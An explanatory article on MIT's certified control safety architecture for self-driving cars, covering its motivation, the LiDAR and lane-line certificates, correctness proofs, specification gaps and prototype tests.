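# Certified Control: MIT's safety architecture for self-driving cars

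## What problem was certified control meant to solve?

Certified control is a safety architecture for self-driving cars. Before the car takes an action, its driving software, called the main controller, has to give a small separate program, called the monitor, evidence that the action is safe. The main controller handles both perception (interpreting raw sensor data as lanes, obstacles and other road users) and planning. If the evidence passes the monitor's check, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor substitutes a safer action, usually braking. The car's safety then doesn't depend on any large neural networks in the main controller, or on the controller being free of undiscovered bugs.

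The idea came from Daniel Jackson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), working with the Toyota Research Institute. Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues first described it in *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars*, at a New York workshop in July 2019, where they called the monitor an "interlock". Chow, Richmond and colleagues followed with a longer draft, *Certified Control*, in 2020, and Jackson, Richmond and colleagues gave the fullest account in a 2021 paper with the same title. The 2020 abstract called the monitor only "potentially verifiable", but the 2021 paper reports a correctness proof for one monitor. A companion paper, *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues (2021), presents the same method but emphasizes perception errors.

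Toyota paid for part of the work, according to *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, the project's page at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues applied for a patent, *Certified control for self-driving cars*, in November 2019, and it was issued in September 2023.

Jackson and colleagues described two sides of the problem in 2021. The first is that autonomous cars crash. They cite the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Tesla owners who showed on social media how their cars repeated mistakes that had already led to fatal accidents. The second is that even if a car is very safe, the public and regulators need grounds for believing it is. Most of the argument for certified control concerns this second side.

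### Evidence from miles driven

Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers by counting deaths on the road would take a very long time, because human drivers in the United States cause so few deaths per mile. Jackson and colleagues put the human rate at one death per 100 million miles, and say a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

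That figure assumes that the fleet kills nobody over those miles. At a rate of r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when n = ln 20 / r, or roughly 3/r. One death per 100 million miles gives 300 million miles. The figure of 275 million corresponds to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which the paper seems to have rounded. In their 2019 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues wrote of billions of miles, citing a RAND Corporation study. Numbers of that size fit the harder task of measuring the death rate rather than just setting an upper limit on it. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about a hundred deaths, and so about nine billion miles.

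The 2021 paper compared the 275 million miles with the 20 million that Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, claimed at the time. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

So the mileage has nearly caught up, but those miles included fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, and Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of them. In San Francisco, a human driver in a Tesla set off a pile-up that struck an empty Waymo. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates this to January 2025. A motorcyclist in Arizona died in 2025 after hitting a Waymo, and a pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026, after the period the mileage covers.

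If the first two count regardless of fault, the same kind of calculation puts the required distance at about 580 million miles instead of 275 million. If they are excluded because Waymo was not at fault, the human benchmark should also exclude drivers who were not at fault. Either way the comparison is rough, since involvement in a fatal crash is not the same measure as deaths per mile. Waymo makes no separate claim about fatalities because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

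Injuries are more common than deaths, and the statistics on them have become strong. In September 2026 Waymo reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The second figure means about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. Waymo did the analysis itself, but used crash reports that federal rules require. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer crashes with injuries and 68% fewer of the kind that people would normally report to the police.

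This considerably weakens the 2021 argument, at least for Waymo in the places where it drives. But the paper's standard was matching an unimpaired human driver, while Waymo's benchmark is the average of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo also notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow.

The 2021 paper raises another objection, absent from the 2020 draft, that more driving does not remove. Once engineers change the code, the accumulated miles were driven by a program that is no longer on the road. Waymo pools its miles across software releases, arguing that splitting the data would reduce statistical power and that research on earlier safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, has pooled data from several manufacturers. That is a fair defence for assessing whether Waymo's service has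 reduced injuries so far, but it helps much less in assessing whether the newest release contains a rare and lethal fault. The pooled average also hides large changes over time. By the Los Angeles Times' figures, Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026.

Still, the paper goes too far when it calls the old evidence "invalidated". Most updates presumably leave most of the code alone, and a long run of good releases is evidence about the company's release process. But using that evidence to judge a new release is a matter of engineering judgement and no longer a statistical test. Waymo takes much the same approach. It uses the crash record as a check after deployment, and decides whether a new release is safe enough based on tests against acceptance criteria and a safety case.

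### The cost of verification

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements in its environment. Jackson and colleagues compare it with the reasons for trusting a new skyscraper. Nobody can test whether the building will fall down, so confidence comes from analysis of its design and the forces on it. For a car, the argument is that the software meets its specification, that the sensors, brakes and people involved behave as the designers assume, and that together these imply the car will not hit anything.

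Experts have to justify the physical links by inspection. Formal verification can justify the software link more strongly. It is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every possible input. Tests cover only the inputs tried, which for a large program are a tiny share of the possible ones.

The drawback of formal verification is the labor it takes. The 2021 paper's main example is seL4, a verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) with about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof is about 200,000 lines long, was written by hand, and took 25 to 30 person-years, or about one person-year for every 330 to 400 lines of code. Very careful development is expensive even without proofs. According to the paper, NASA's flight software costs more than $1,000 per line, compared with $10 to $50 for ordinary software.

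Jackson and colleagues give two reasons why spending more money might not make it possible to verify a neural network. First, a proof has to show that a program meets a specification, but nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian, which is why developers use machine learning for perception. Second, the automated reasoning tools of the time could not handle networks of this size or the non-linear functions inside them.

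If proof is this expensive, it makes sense to shrink the system's trusted base, which is the set of parts that must work correctly for the safety property to hold. Everything outside it can fail without making the system unsafe. Encrypted messaging works this way. As long as the programs that encrypt and decrypt at the two ends are correct, a faulty or even hostile network between them cannot expose a message or alter it unnoticed. But the safety case must also show that the untrusted parts cannot interfere with the trusted ones.

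Engineers usually keep the trusted base of a moving machine small by adding a monitor, which watches a complicated controller and overrides it when safety is at risk. They then need to prove only the monitor correct. The Boeing 777 uses a similar design. Its main controller is complex and highly optimised, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

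This works when the controller is the hardest part to trust, but in a self-driving car the hardest part to trust is perception. Monitors in established designs, such as the Simplex architecture, use the perception software's interpretation of the scene without checking it. If that software misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no information about the pedestrian either, so the trusted base again includes the neural networks.

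### "Choose two"

One might try giving the monitor a simple perception system of its own. Jackson and colleagues write that this appealed to them at first, and that they then concluded it would not work. Their reasoning starts from three properties that a monitor ought to have:

- It should be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough to prove correct.
- It should be tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when necessary. Emergency braking on an empty highway is itself dangerous.
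- It should be sensitive, meaning that it intervenes whenever necessary, and early enough to prevent a collision and not just soften it.

Verifiability, tolerance and sensitivity are each easy to achieve alone. (The 2020 draft uses "honest" for tolerant and "sound" for sensitive.) A monitor that never lets the car move is perfectly sensitive, and one that never intervenes is perfectly tolerant; both are trivial to verify. A monitor that is both tolerant and sensitive is harder to build, because it has to tell dangerous situations from harmless ones. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues gives the example of a pedestrian running across the street and a plastic bag blowing in the wind. Telling them apart takes perception about as sophisticated as the main controller's, and then nobody can verify the monitor. This is why the later papers use the heading "choose two".

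Existing systems seem to fit the pattern. Automatic emergency braking uses radar and is fairly simple, but it may brake too late to avoid a crash, so it is not sensitive in this sense. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system.

The paper's worked example is snow. A LiDAR sensor measures positions by bouncing laser light off objects, and in a snowfall some of the light comes back from snowflakes. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when more than a fraction t of the LiDAR points lie within some critical distance. Snow alone puts a fraction s of the points there, and a motorcycle ahead puts a fraction m there. The threshold t must be at least s to avoid false alarms and less than m to catch the motorcycle. This is possible only if s is smaller than m, which may well not be true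 in thick snow.

Set t very low, at 1% say, and the car brakes for a flurry. At 90% it will drive calmly through almost any snowfall, and also into almost any obstacle. Even 10%, which sounds cautious, fails to catch a motorcycle that blocks less than a tenth of the points, and heavy snow could still set it off. (The 2021 paper blames the 90% threshold for the false alarms, which looks like a slip, since a higher threshold makes them rarer. The argument does not depend on it.)

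Snowflakes show up as scattered points and a motorcycle as a clump, so the monitor could improve on a bare threshold by discarding points that have few neighbours. But this would add a snow-filtering algorithm to the program that somebody has to verify.

This is probably less of a problem than the example suggests. A filter of this kind needs no machine learning and is much shorter than seL4, so a determined team could perhaps prove that its code meets its specification. But the proof would not show that isolated points really are snow. They might come from a thin branch lying across the road, and a correct filter would delete the branch. The paper's argument is stronger for cameras, because finding lanes or pedestrians in an image generally takes a neural network, and there is no specification to verify the network against.

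"Choose two" is therefore an argument about what engineers could verify around 2020, and nobody has proved it as a theorem. Chow and colleagues softened it themselves. Their 2020 draft said that the classic monitor "fails to satisfy" all three properties and is "thus insufficient"; a year later they changed this to "unlikely to satisfy" and "thus not ideal". A verified perception system good enough for traffic would undo the argument. Without one, they left perception in the main controller and had the monitor check the evidence that the main controller finds, because they thought checking evidence was much easier than finding it.

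## How does the monitor check that an action is safe?

The monitor requires and checks a new certificate in every control cycle. Each certificate contains the main controller's proposed action, some readings signed by the sensor, and, where needed, an interpretation of those readings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

### One control cycle

In the 2019 design by Jackson and colleagues, each sensor timestamps and signs its readings and sends them to the main controller. The main controller interprets the scene, picks an action (which may just be to carry on) and selects the readings that support it. It sends these to the monitor as a certificate. The monitor checks the signatures and times, then tests the readings against a safety argument that engineers worked out when they designed the car. If the certificate passes, the monitor forwards the action to a low-level controller,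 which operates the brakes, throttle and steering. If it fails, the monitor normally brakes, though the patent application by Jackson and colleagues also allows the monitor to steer or use the throttle.

The monitor also has to act when no certificate arrives. In a camera-based version that Jackson and colleagues built later, the monitor stopped the car after 0.8 seconds without a certificate and rejected any image older than that. A car at 20 m/s covers 16 m in 0.8 seconds, so a real design would have to add that distance to the car's stopping distance.

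The sensors, monitor, low-level controller and actuators stay in the trusted base. If a LiDAR unit measures distances wrongly, it will sign the wrong distances and the monitor will accept them. The safety case also depends on the signing keys, the clocks and whatever stops the main controller from sending commands straight to the brakes. Perception, planning and sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors), which make up most of the software, are no longer in the trusted base.

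Jackson and colleagues illustrated the cycle in 2019 with a car driving at 10 m/s on a straight highway, 100 m behind another car. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 5 m/s² that is 10 m from a speed of 10 m/s, and 40 m from 20 m/s. The main controller proposes speeding up to 20 m/s. Its certificate contains:

- the current speed, signed by a unit that times the rotation of the wheels
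- a few signed LiDAR points on the car in front
- the claimed distance of 100 m
- the proposed speed of 20 m/s

The monitor checks that the readings are genuine and recent, that the claimed distance is no greater than the distances in the LiDAR points, and that the car could stop within the claimed distance. Here the action passes because the car needs 40 m to stop and the claimed distance is 100 m, so it would have room to stop even if the car in front halted instantly.

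The margin is smaller than it looks because the car uses up road while speeding up. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², it needs 5 seconds and 75 m to reach 20 m/s. If the car in front stopped dead at the start, only 25 m would then remain. The repeated checks prevent a crash here, because the monitor would reject the action and brake once less than 40 m remained. At that point the car would be travelling at about 18 m/s and need 34 m to stop.

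### Finding and checking

Many problems are much harder to solve than to check. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid takes about a minute. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan used this difference in their work on program checking, which Jackson and colleagues cite as a precedent. A small checker tests each answer a program produces, so nobody has to prove the whole program correct.

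Some answers are hard to check, though. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a program that decides whether two networks have the same shape. If the program says yes, it can supply a matching between the nodes for a checker to go through link by link. To check a no, the checker would seemingly have to try every possible matching, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for 20 nodes. Blum avoided this with random tests. The checker secretly picks one of the two networks, scrambles it and asks the program which one it was. If the networks do have the same shape, the program can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

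Proof-carrying code is a closer precedent. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) showed how an operating system's kernel, or core, could safely run code from an untrusted source. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, the code's supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it, and the kernel checks the proof before running the code. Checking the proofs is easy, and Necula and Lee found that the main practical difficulty was generating them.

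A driving certificate differs from a proof about code in two ways. It concerns a single moment, so the monitor has to check a new one in every cycle, whereas the kernel checks a proof once and the result covers every run of the code. It also concerns the outside world. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the host can validate a proof without cryptography. This works because the host already has the code the proof is about. The monitor's only information about the road is the readings in the certificate, so it needs a way to check that they are real.

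### Signatures and timestamps

The readings reach the monitor through the main controller, which is untrusted. Without signatures, a faulty or hacked controller could send the monitor fake LiDAR points showing an empty road.

Richmond (2020), in *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, her MIT master's thesis, describes a simple way to sign them. The sensor and the monitor share a secret s. For a point p measured at time t, the sensor sends p and t along with H(p‖t‖s), where ‖ means joining the data end to end and H is a cryptographic hash function. The monitor computes the same hash and compares. The main controller does not know s, so it cannot produce a valid hash for a point that it made up. (The LiDAR monitor on the group's model car left this step out, and the group tested signatures separately.)

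The timestamp prevents a replay attack, in which the controller sends genuine readings from an earlier moment when the road was clear. The monitor can catch this only if its clock agrees with the sensor's.

The time limit also has to be short. Richmond's scheme signs each point separately, so if the limit spans several scans, a malicious controller could mix points from different moments. Somebody walking at 1.4 m/s moves 0.7 m in half a second, more than the width of a body. The controller could then cover each part of the lane with a reading from a moment when that part was clear, and the pedestrian would not appear in the certificate. Requiring all points to come from one scan would prevent this.

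Signatures show only that the readings came from the sensor. Richmond's scheme does not cover physical attacks, such as putting reflective surfaces on the road to confuse the LiDAR.

### The LiDAR certificate

A LiDAR point is direct evidence that the line from the sensor to that point was clear, but a few points are not enough to show that the whole lane is clear. In 2019, Jackson and colleagues gave the example of a trailer loaded with pipes, where the laser might pass through the pipes and make the trailer seem further away than it is. They suggested requiring more points, which the 2021 certificate does by limiting the gaps between points.

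Its purpose is to show that the car can continue straight ahead. Each point has coordinates (f, r, u), the distances in metres forward, right and up from the sensor. D is the minimum acceptable distance, normally the stopping distance. Since the points lie at different distances, the monitor first projects them onto an upright plane at distance D by multiplying r and u by D/f. The projected coordinates are r′ and u′. The controller arranges the points in rows from left to right, orders the rows from top to bottom and gives row i a nominal height hᵢ. Jackson and colleagues specify six tests, and the certificate has to pass all of them:

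- Minimum distance: every point has f ≥ D.
- Row-height conformance: every point lies close to the nominal height of its row, so |u′ − hᵢ| ≤ e.
- Row separation: neighbouring rows are close together, so |hᵢ − hᵢ₊₁| ≤ v.
- Horizontal density: neighbouring points in a row have values of r′ that differ by at most δ.
- Horizontal spread: each row starts at or beyond the left edge of the lane and ends at or beyond the right edge.
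- Vertical spread: the first nominal height is at or above the top of the required area, and the last is at or below the bottom.

Because of the projection, the limits on spacing are limits on angles. Richmond gives a setting that rules out obstacles 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m. At 96 m, her stopping distance for 70 mph, the same angle spans 90 cm, so the setting can rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle.

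Richmond also explains why the controller cannot hide an obstacle by choosing which points to include. Suppose a mailbox stands in the lane, closer than the stopping distance. If the certificate includes any point on the mailbox, it fails the minimum distance test. If the controller leaves all those points out, the certificate has a gap and fails the density or spread test. If the controller fills the gap with invented points, the signatures do not match.

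The limits on gap size let the controller delete snowflakes with an unverified algorithm, because each deletion leaves only a small gap. If the algorithm wrongly deletes a fallen branch, it leaves a larger gap. The monitor then brakes, provided the branch is big enough for the gap to exceed the limits.

The controller doesn't need to send every remaining point. Richmond's version goes along each row from the left, each time keeping the furthest point within the allowed spacing of the last one it kept. This cut a scan of more than 25,000 points to about 70.

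### What was proved

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the six tests. They used Hoare logic, a method in which the programmer writes assertions between the lines of a program and shows that each follows from the one before. For a loop, the assertion has to remain true on every pass. Here the assertion is roughly that, after i rows, the result is "true" exactly when all i rows have passed their tests. They showed separately that every loop ends.

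No software checked this proof, but the code follows the specification so closely that a mistake seems unlikely. The proof doesn't cover data of the wrong type, which Python would accept. The published listing also isn't valid Python, because it uses operators such as "&&" that the language lacks.

The proof about the code does not show that a certificate that passes the tests rules out a large obstacle. To show that, Jackson and colleagues use what they call the line segment lemma. If points x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ lie on a line, with x₀ within δ of a left boundary, xₙ₋₁ within δ of a right boundary, and each point within δ of the next, then any segment longer than δ between the two boundaries contains at least one of the points. This is because a segment containing no point would have to fit inside a gap, and no gap is longer than δ.

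Z3, an automated theorem prover, also found no counterexample to the lemma for any number of points from 3 to 99, a limit the written proof does not have.

The lemma assumes that the end points are within δ of the lane edges, whereas the code requires them to be at or beyond the edges, possibly far beyond. This mismatch is harmless because a segment inside the lane must still fit into a gap to avoid all the points.

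The last step is an informal argument that applies the lemma to the real road. If an obstacle larger than the limits stood closer than D, at least one of the certificate's points would lie on it. The laser would have bounced off the obstacle and the sensor would have measured a distance below D, so the certificate would have failed the minimum distance test.

### From the lemma to the road

The informal step assumes that the obstacle is solid and roughly rectangular from the front. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the check could miss a tall, thin object or a slanting one, and Richmond sketches a staircase-shaped obstacle that runs between the scan rows. The specification in Appendix B of the 2021 paper also has several problems that the paper does not mention.

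One problem is an arithmetic error. According to the paper, the certificate rules out any obstacle wider than δ and taller than v + e, where v is the row spacing and e is the allowed vertical deviation. But the points in one row can all lie e above its nominal height while the points in the row below all lie e below theirs, which makes the gap between the rows v + 2e. With a spacing of 10 cm and a deviation of 1 cm, the paper's limit is 11 cm but the gap can be 12 cm, so an obstacle 11.5 cm tall can fit between the rows, however wide it is.

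Changing the limit to v + 2e repairs the argument. The lemma then implies that some row's nominal height is at least e below the obstacle's top and at least e above its bottom, so every point in that row is at the right height to hit the obstacle. Applying the lemma again along the row shows that at least one of those points hits it.

A more serious problem is that neither the specification nor the code checks that the number of nominal heights matches the number of rows. Suppose a controller sends a single row of points at the top of the required area, but two nominal heights, one for the top and one for the bottom. The vertical spread test passes because it uses only the first and last heights. The row separation test makes one comparison fewer than there are rows, so here it makes none. A single row of genuine points passing over the roof of a stationary car would therefore be enough to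 pass both tests. Jackson and colleagues presumably assumed that the two lists have the same length, and one extra comparison in the code would enforce it. The proof that the code meets its specification could not have caught the problem, because the specification omits the same comparison.

Another problem is that the region the certificate covers narrows toward the car. Laser rays spread out from the sensor, so rays that just cover the lane at distance D form a pyramid with its tip at the sensor. If a lane is 3.6 m wide, about the US freeway standard, and the stopping distance is 40 m, the pyramid is as wide as the lane at 40 m. At 10 m it is only 0.9 m wide, about half the width of a typical car.

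The pyramid also narrows vertically. If the sensor is 2 m above a flat road and the lowest ray meets the road 40 m ahead, that ray is still 1.5 m above the road at 10 m. A small child standing directly in front of the car would be below that ray.

Earlier certificates mostly fill this gap for stationary obstacles. When the car was 30 m further back, the same spot was 40 m away, and the pyramid covered the full width of the lane there. But the monitor keeps no record of past certificates. If it starts braking for an obstacle near the edge of the lane, and D stays fixed as it did on the model car, the obstacle can drop out of the pyramid as the car approaches, and a later certificate could then pass. Earlier certificates also don't cover a lane the car has just entered or somebody who has just stepped into the road.

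In the last case, the car often could not have stopped in time. If someone steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² slows the car only to about 17 m/s before impact. The gap causes fewer avoidable collisions than the geometry might suggest, but a passing certificate still does not show that the lane is clear up to the stopping distance.

It would probably be better to let the required distance depend on the direction of the ray than to widen the rectangle. A ray that leaves the lane after 10 m would then only need to be clear for 10 m. Rays that end on the road surface would need some allowance for slopes and bumps. A rectangle wide enough to cover the whole lane at 10 m would have to be 14.4 m wide at 40 m, and traffic in the neighbouring lanes would constantly make the certificate fail.

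The paper is also unclear about who sets the limits. It lists D, the lane edges and the spacing limits among the parameters "comprising the LiDAR certificate", and the main controller builds the certificate. Read literally, this lets the controller choose the standard it has to meet. It could set D to 10 cm, or δ to the width of the lane, and almost any scan would pass. The proof would still hold, but its guarantee would be useless. In proof-carrying code, by contrast, the supplier of the code has no control over the safety policy.

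Richmond fixed the lane size and the minimum distance in the monitor's own code, and Jackson and colleagues called the limit on horizontal gaps "pre-specified" in their 2020 draft, so the group probably did not intend the literal reading. Fixed numbers suit a model car that always drives at about the same speed, but a real car needs a longer D at higher speeds and more closely spaced points to detect the same obstacle further away.

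The monitor would therefore have to calculate the limits itself from a signed speed reading, like the one in the 2019 example. This needs little extra code, but it adds the speed sensor and an assumption about braking to the trusted base. That assumption could be wrong on ice, where a car might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 200 m instead of 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. The lane edges are harder to determine because roads bend, and the group designed a separate certificate for them based on camera images.

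## What did the prototypes show?

Jackson and colleagues wanted to find out whether a car with certified control would behave plausibly, how much the trusted base would shrink, and whether anyone could verify the monitor. They built one monitor for LiDAR, one for lane lines seen by a camera, and one that combined the two. They tested the monitors on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a camera and a LiDAR scanner that had sixteen rows of lasers. The controller and the monitor were Python programs running on Linux.

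### Confetti and cables

In one LiDAR test the group dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow. The controller treated points with few neighbours as snow and left them out of the certificate. The monitor accepted the certificate, which was right because the car had enough room ahead.

In another test, the group used plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded the points on the cables as snow. This left a gap wider than the monitor allowed, so the monitor rejected the certificate.

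Richmond describes the tests as two data points, one on either side of the boundary between safe and unsafe. The tests can support little more than that, because neither she nor Jackson and colleagues report how many times they ran each test or how often the monitor was wrong. Wang (2020), in *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception via physical testing*, describes the scenarios he tried on the car and in simulation as simple. Chow (2021), in *Certified Control in autonomous vehicles with visual lane finding and LiDAR*, likewise presents examples in which the monitors caught unsafe situations.

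At the gap limit described earlier (3.5 cm at 3.7 m), the average certificate was 3 kilobytes. Jackson and colleagues wrote in their 2020 draft that checking it took tens of milliseconds. Richmond measured 0.586 ms on a laptop for a certificate of about 70 points. Her figure is well under the roughly 50 ms between scans.

The gap limit also restricts how much snow the monitor can tolerate. The angle that spans 3.5 cm at 3.7 m spans just under 1 cm at 1 m, so a clump of snow 1 cm wide and a metre from the sensor would make the car brake. A looser limit would let the car drive through heavier snow, but it could then hit larger branches. Jackson and colleagues say only that the method should work if the snow is spread fairly evenly and is not a white-out.

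A paper bag and a falling rock of the same size leave the same gap, so the monitor brakes for both.

### How much code was left to trust?

The group counted lines of code to measure how much certified control shrinks the trusted base.

| LiDAR prototype | 2020 draft | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 82 | 32 |
| Controller: the group's own code | 167 | 98 |
| Controller: libraries | 2,064 | 2,064 |
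| Controller: total | 2,231 | 2,162 |

The group shrank the monitor by moving some of its work to the controller. The earlier monitor sorted the points and tracked the highest and lowest point in each row. In the later version, the controller sorts the points and includes the row heights in the certificate. The proof covers this later version, but the car ran the earlier one. Jackson and colleagues call the two functionally indistinguishable but do not prove it.

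By these counts, the controller was 27 times as long as the monitor in 2020 and 68 times as long in 2021. But over 90% of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, one for arrays and one for finding a point's nearest neighbours. If only the group's own code is counted, the controller was two to three times as long as the monitor. The counts also leave out Linux and the Python interpreter, which the monitor depends on. Jackson and colleagues expect a real car to use a language better suited to verification, such as SPARK Ada.

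The more useful result is that the monitor had only 32 lines, few enough to prove correct by hand. The car may not have needed a certificate to achieve this. The controller used the neighbour library to recognise snow, but it could instead have dropped every point closer than the stopping distance. If any selection of points from a scan would pass the monitor's tests, the points left after this step would pass too. Snowflakes beyond that distance do no harm, because a point on one still shows that the line to it was clear.

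A conventional monitor could do this itself, using the raw scan. Richmond came close to testing this when she sent her monitor almost the whole scan of more than 25,000 points. The monitor took 3.3 ms, slower than 0.586 ms but well under 50 ms. So in the LiDAR example, a simple monitor connected directly to the sensor could probably have been about as verifiable, tolerant and sensitive as the certified control monitor, without signatures. Cameras are a better test of the architecture because there is no such shortcut for finding lanes in an image.

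### Lane lines

The lane certificate contains a camera image, the controller's estimate of the two lane lines, and a matrix that converts between the camera's view and a view from above. It also includes brightness thresholds that help the monitor pick out the paint. The controller describes each line as a quadratic curve in the view from above.

The monitor first checks that the two curves stay about the same distance apart and that this distance is close to the local standard, which is 12 feet on US freeways.

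It then checks that the lines match the image. It picks out edges and bright areas in the image, converts the proposed lines into the camera's view, and makes a template from each one, with positive values along the line and negative values on both sides. It slides each template over the processed image to find the best match. The best match must be strong enough and lie on the proposed line.

Jackson and colleagues ran this monitor on recorded drives from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The recordings, from the public dataset Comma2k19, included a rainy night and roads other than highways. The monitor detected several cases where openpilot misplaced the lane lines, although openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds each time.

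The drives were recordings, so the monitor's decisions had no effect on the car, and it is hard to tell whether the monitor would have prevented any accidents. At 20 m/s, a car covers 60 m in three seconds, which is far enough to leave its lane. But braking hard for an error that is about to correct itself can also cause a crash.

On the model car, the group marked lanes with coloured tape and added stray pieces to mislead a simple lane detector. The monitor rejected the wrong lines every time.

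The monitor also rejected some correct lines in the recorded drives. One lane line was so faded that the match was too weak, and others were hidden by cars waiting at a stoplight. Jackson and colleagues argue that the monitor merely exposes a lack of evidence, and that designers willing to rely on faint lines can lower the threshold. This is a reasonable answer for faded paint, but cars routinely queue at stoplights, and a car that can't move without visible lines might get stuck there. The group suggested letting evidence build up over several images, which would require the monitor to remember earlier images or the controller to resend them.

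Each lane certificate was about 45 kilobytes, and a laptop took 0.18 seconds on average to check one. A car at 20 m/s travels 3.6 m in that time. Jackson and colleagues considered the check too slow for a real car, but within a factor of ten of the required speed.

The monitor had 325 lines of code, including 90 for library calls, compared with 1,072 for the controller that found the tape. The gap would be much larger with openpilot, whose lane finder is a neural network with about 33 layers. Nobody has verified the lane monitor, and a proof would establish less than the LiDAR proof did. Jackson and colleagues call the lane certificate "inherently less trustworthy" because lane lines are a social convention and do not physically show that the way is clear.

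The lane monitor also has a loophole that the researchers do not discuss. It takes the conversion matrix from the certificate, which the untrusted controller supplies. For any two straight lines that don't cross in the image, some matrix makes them parallel and 12 feet apart when seen from above. A malicious controller could therefore pass off a kerb and a crack in the road as the edges of a lane, if both showed up clearly enough. Storing the camera's calibration in the monitor, or limiting how far the matrix may differ from it, would close the loophole.

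### Lines that are not on the road

Some Tesla cars have swerved toward concrete barriers, apparently because their software mistook a band of sunlight on the barrier for a lane line. The group tested one image of this, and the lane monitor rejected the false line because of its geometry. But another band of light might run parallel to the real line, so the group added LiDAR points on the lane lines to the certificate and had the monitor check that those points were at ground level.

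To test this, they stuck one line of tape to the floor and raised the other on a table and the backs of laptops. From the car's position, the two looked like an ordinary lane. The monitor correctly rejected the certificate because the points on the raised line were above the ground.

The monitor needs the location of the ground, which the controller computed with an algorithm called RANSAC. RANSAC repeatedly picks three random LiDAR points, draws the plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to it, then keeps the plane with the most points near it. The controller's version ignored planes too steep or too high to be the road. In the tape test, the controller sent the monitor the resulting plane without any evidence, so the ground detector was still in the trusted base.

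Richmond then designed a separate certificate for the ground. It contains points from the lowest row of laser beams, which should hit the road close to the car, and a dense patch of points elsewhere on the same plane. In a test on a single scan, the monitor accepted a valid certificate and rejected two faulty ones, one with lowest-row points off the plane and one with too few lowest-row points. Checking a valid certificate took about a millisecond, but generating one sometimes took the controller more than 20 seconds.

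The method also assumes a flat road. Richmond calls this a severe limitation, since on a flat road the monitor could just calculate the ground's position from the sensor's height and angle.

### Signatures and faulty controllers

Richmond and three fellow students timed four ways of signing LiDAR points in a simulation. With the shared-secret method described earlier, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 ms. Ed25519, a fast public-key method that needs no shared secret, took 18 ms. Two older public-key methods, RSA and DSS, took 506 ms and 806 ms, far too long for a scan every 50 ms.

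The test used 100 points because a certificate contains about 70. But the sensor has to sign the whole scan, because it signs its readings before the controller selects from them. Richmond's laptop took 0.65 ms to sign 100 points with the shared secret. At that rate, 25,000 points would take about 160 ms, three times the interval between scans. Dedicated hardware should be much faster than Python on a 2017 laptop, so the problem is probably solvable, but the published timings don't show whether it is.

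The group also tested signatures on camera images. They ran the sensor, controller, monitor and actuators as four isolated programs on one computer. The simulated sensor picked dashcam images at random, added the time and signed them. Jackson and colleagues then wrote four malicious controllers:

- one proposed false lane lines
- one altered the image or its timestamp
- one sent old images
- one sent nothing

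The monitor detected all four attacks, which were simple. Because the images were unrelated, the test showed that the programs handled messages correctly, but not how a car would drive. The programs also shared one clock, which a real sensor and monitor might not do.

### Whole scenes in simulation

The LiDAR certificate only shows that the space ahead is empty, which is a problem in traffic because the car in front is often within stopping distance, even at a normal following distance. Guajardo and colleagues designed a certificate that accounts for what the obstacles are doing. They also wanted to catch perception errors directly, and cite a study of nearly 160,000 self-driving software disengagements in which perception errors directly caused 21%.

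Their controller divides the LiDAR points into objects, gives each object a velocity, and labels the ones that are part of the ground. The monitor makes five checks:

- Neighbouring points in an object are close together.
- All the points in an object move at about the same velocity.
- Every cell of a grid covering the view ahead contains at least one point.
- Points labelled as ground are at ground level.
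- No object is within the distance the car needs to avoid hitting it, given both their speeds.

The first two checks are meant to stop the controller from merging separate objects, such as a pedestrian and a car, and the grid check is meant to stop it from leaving an object out.

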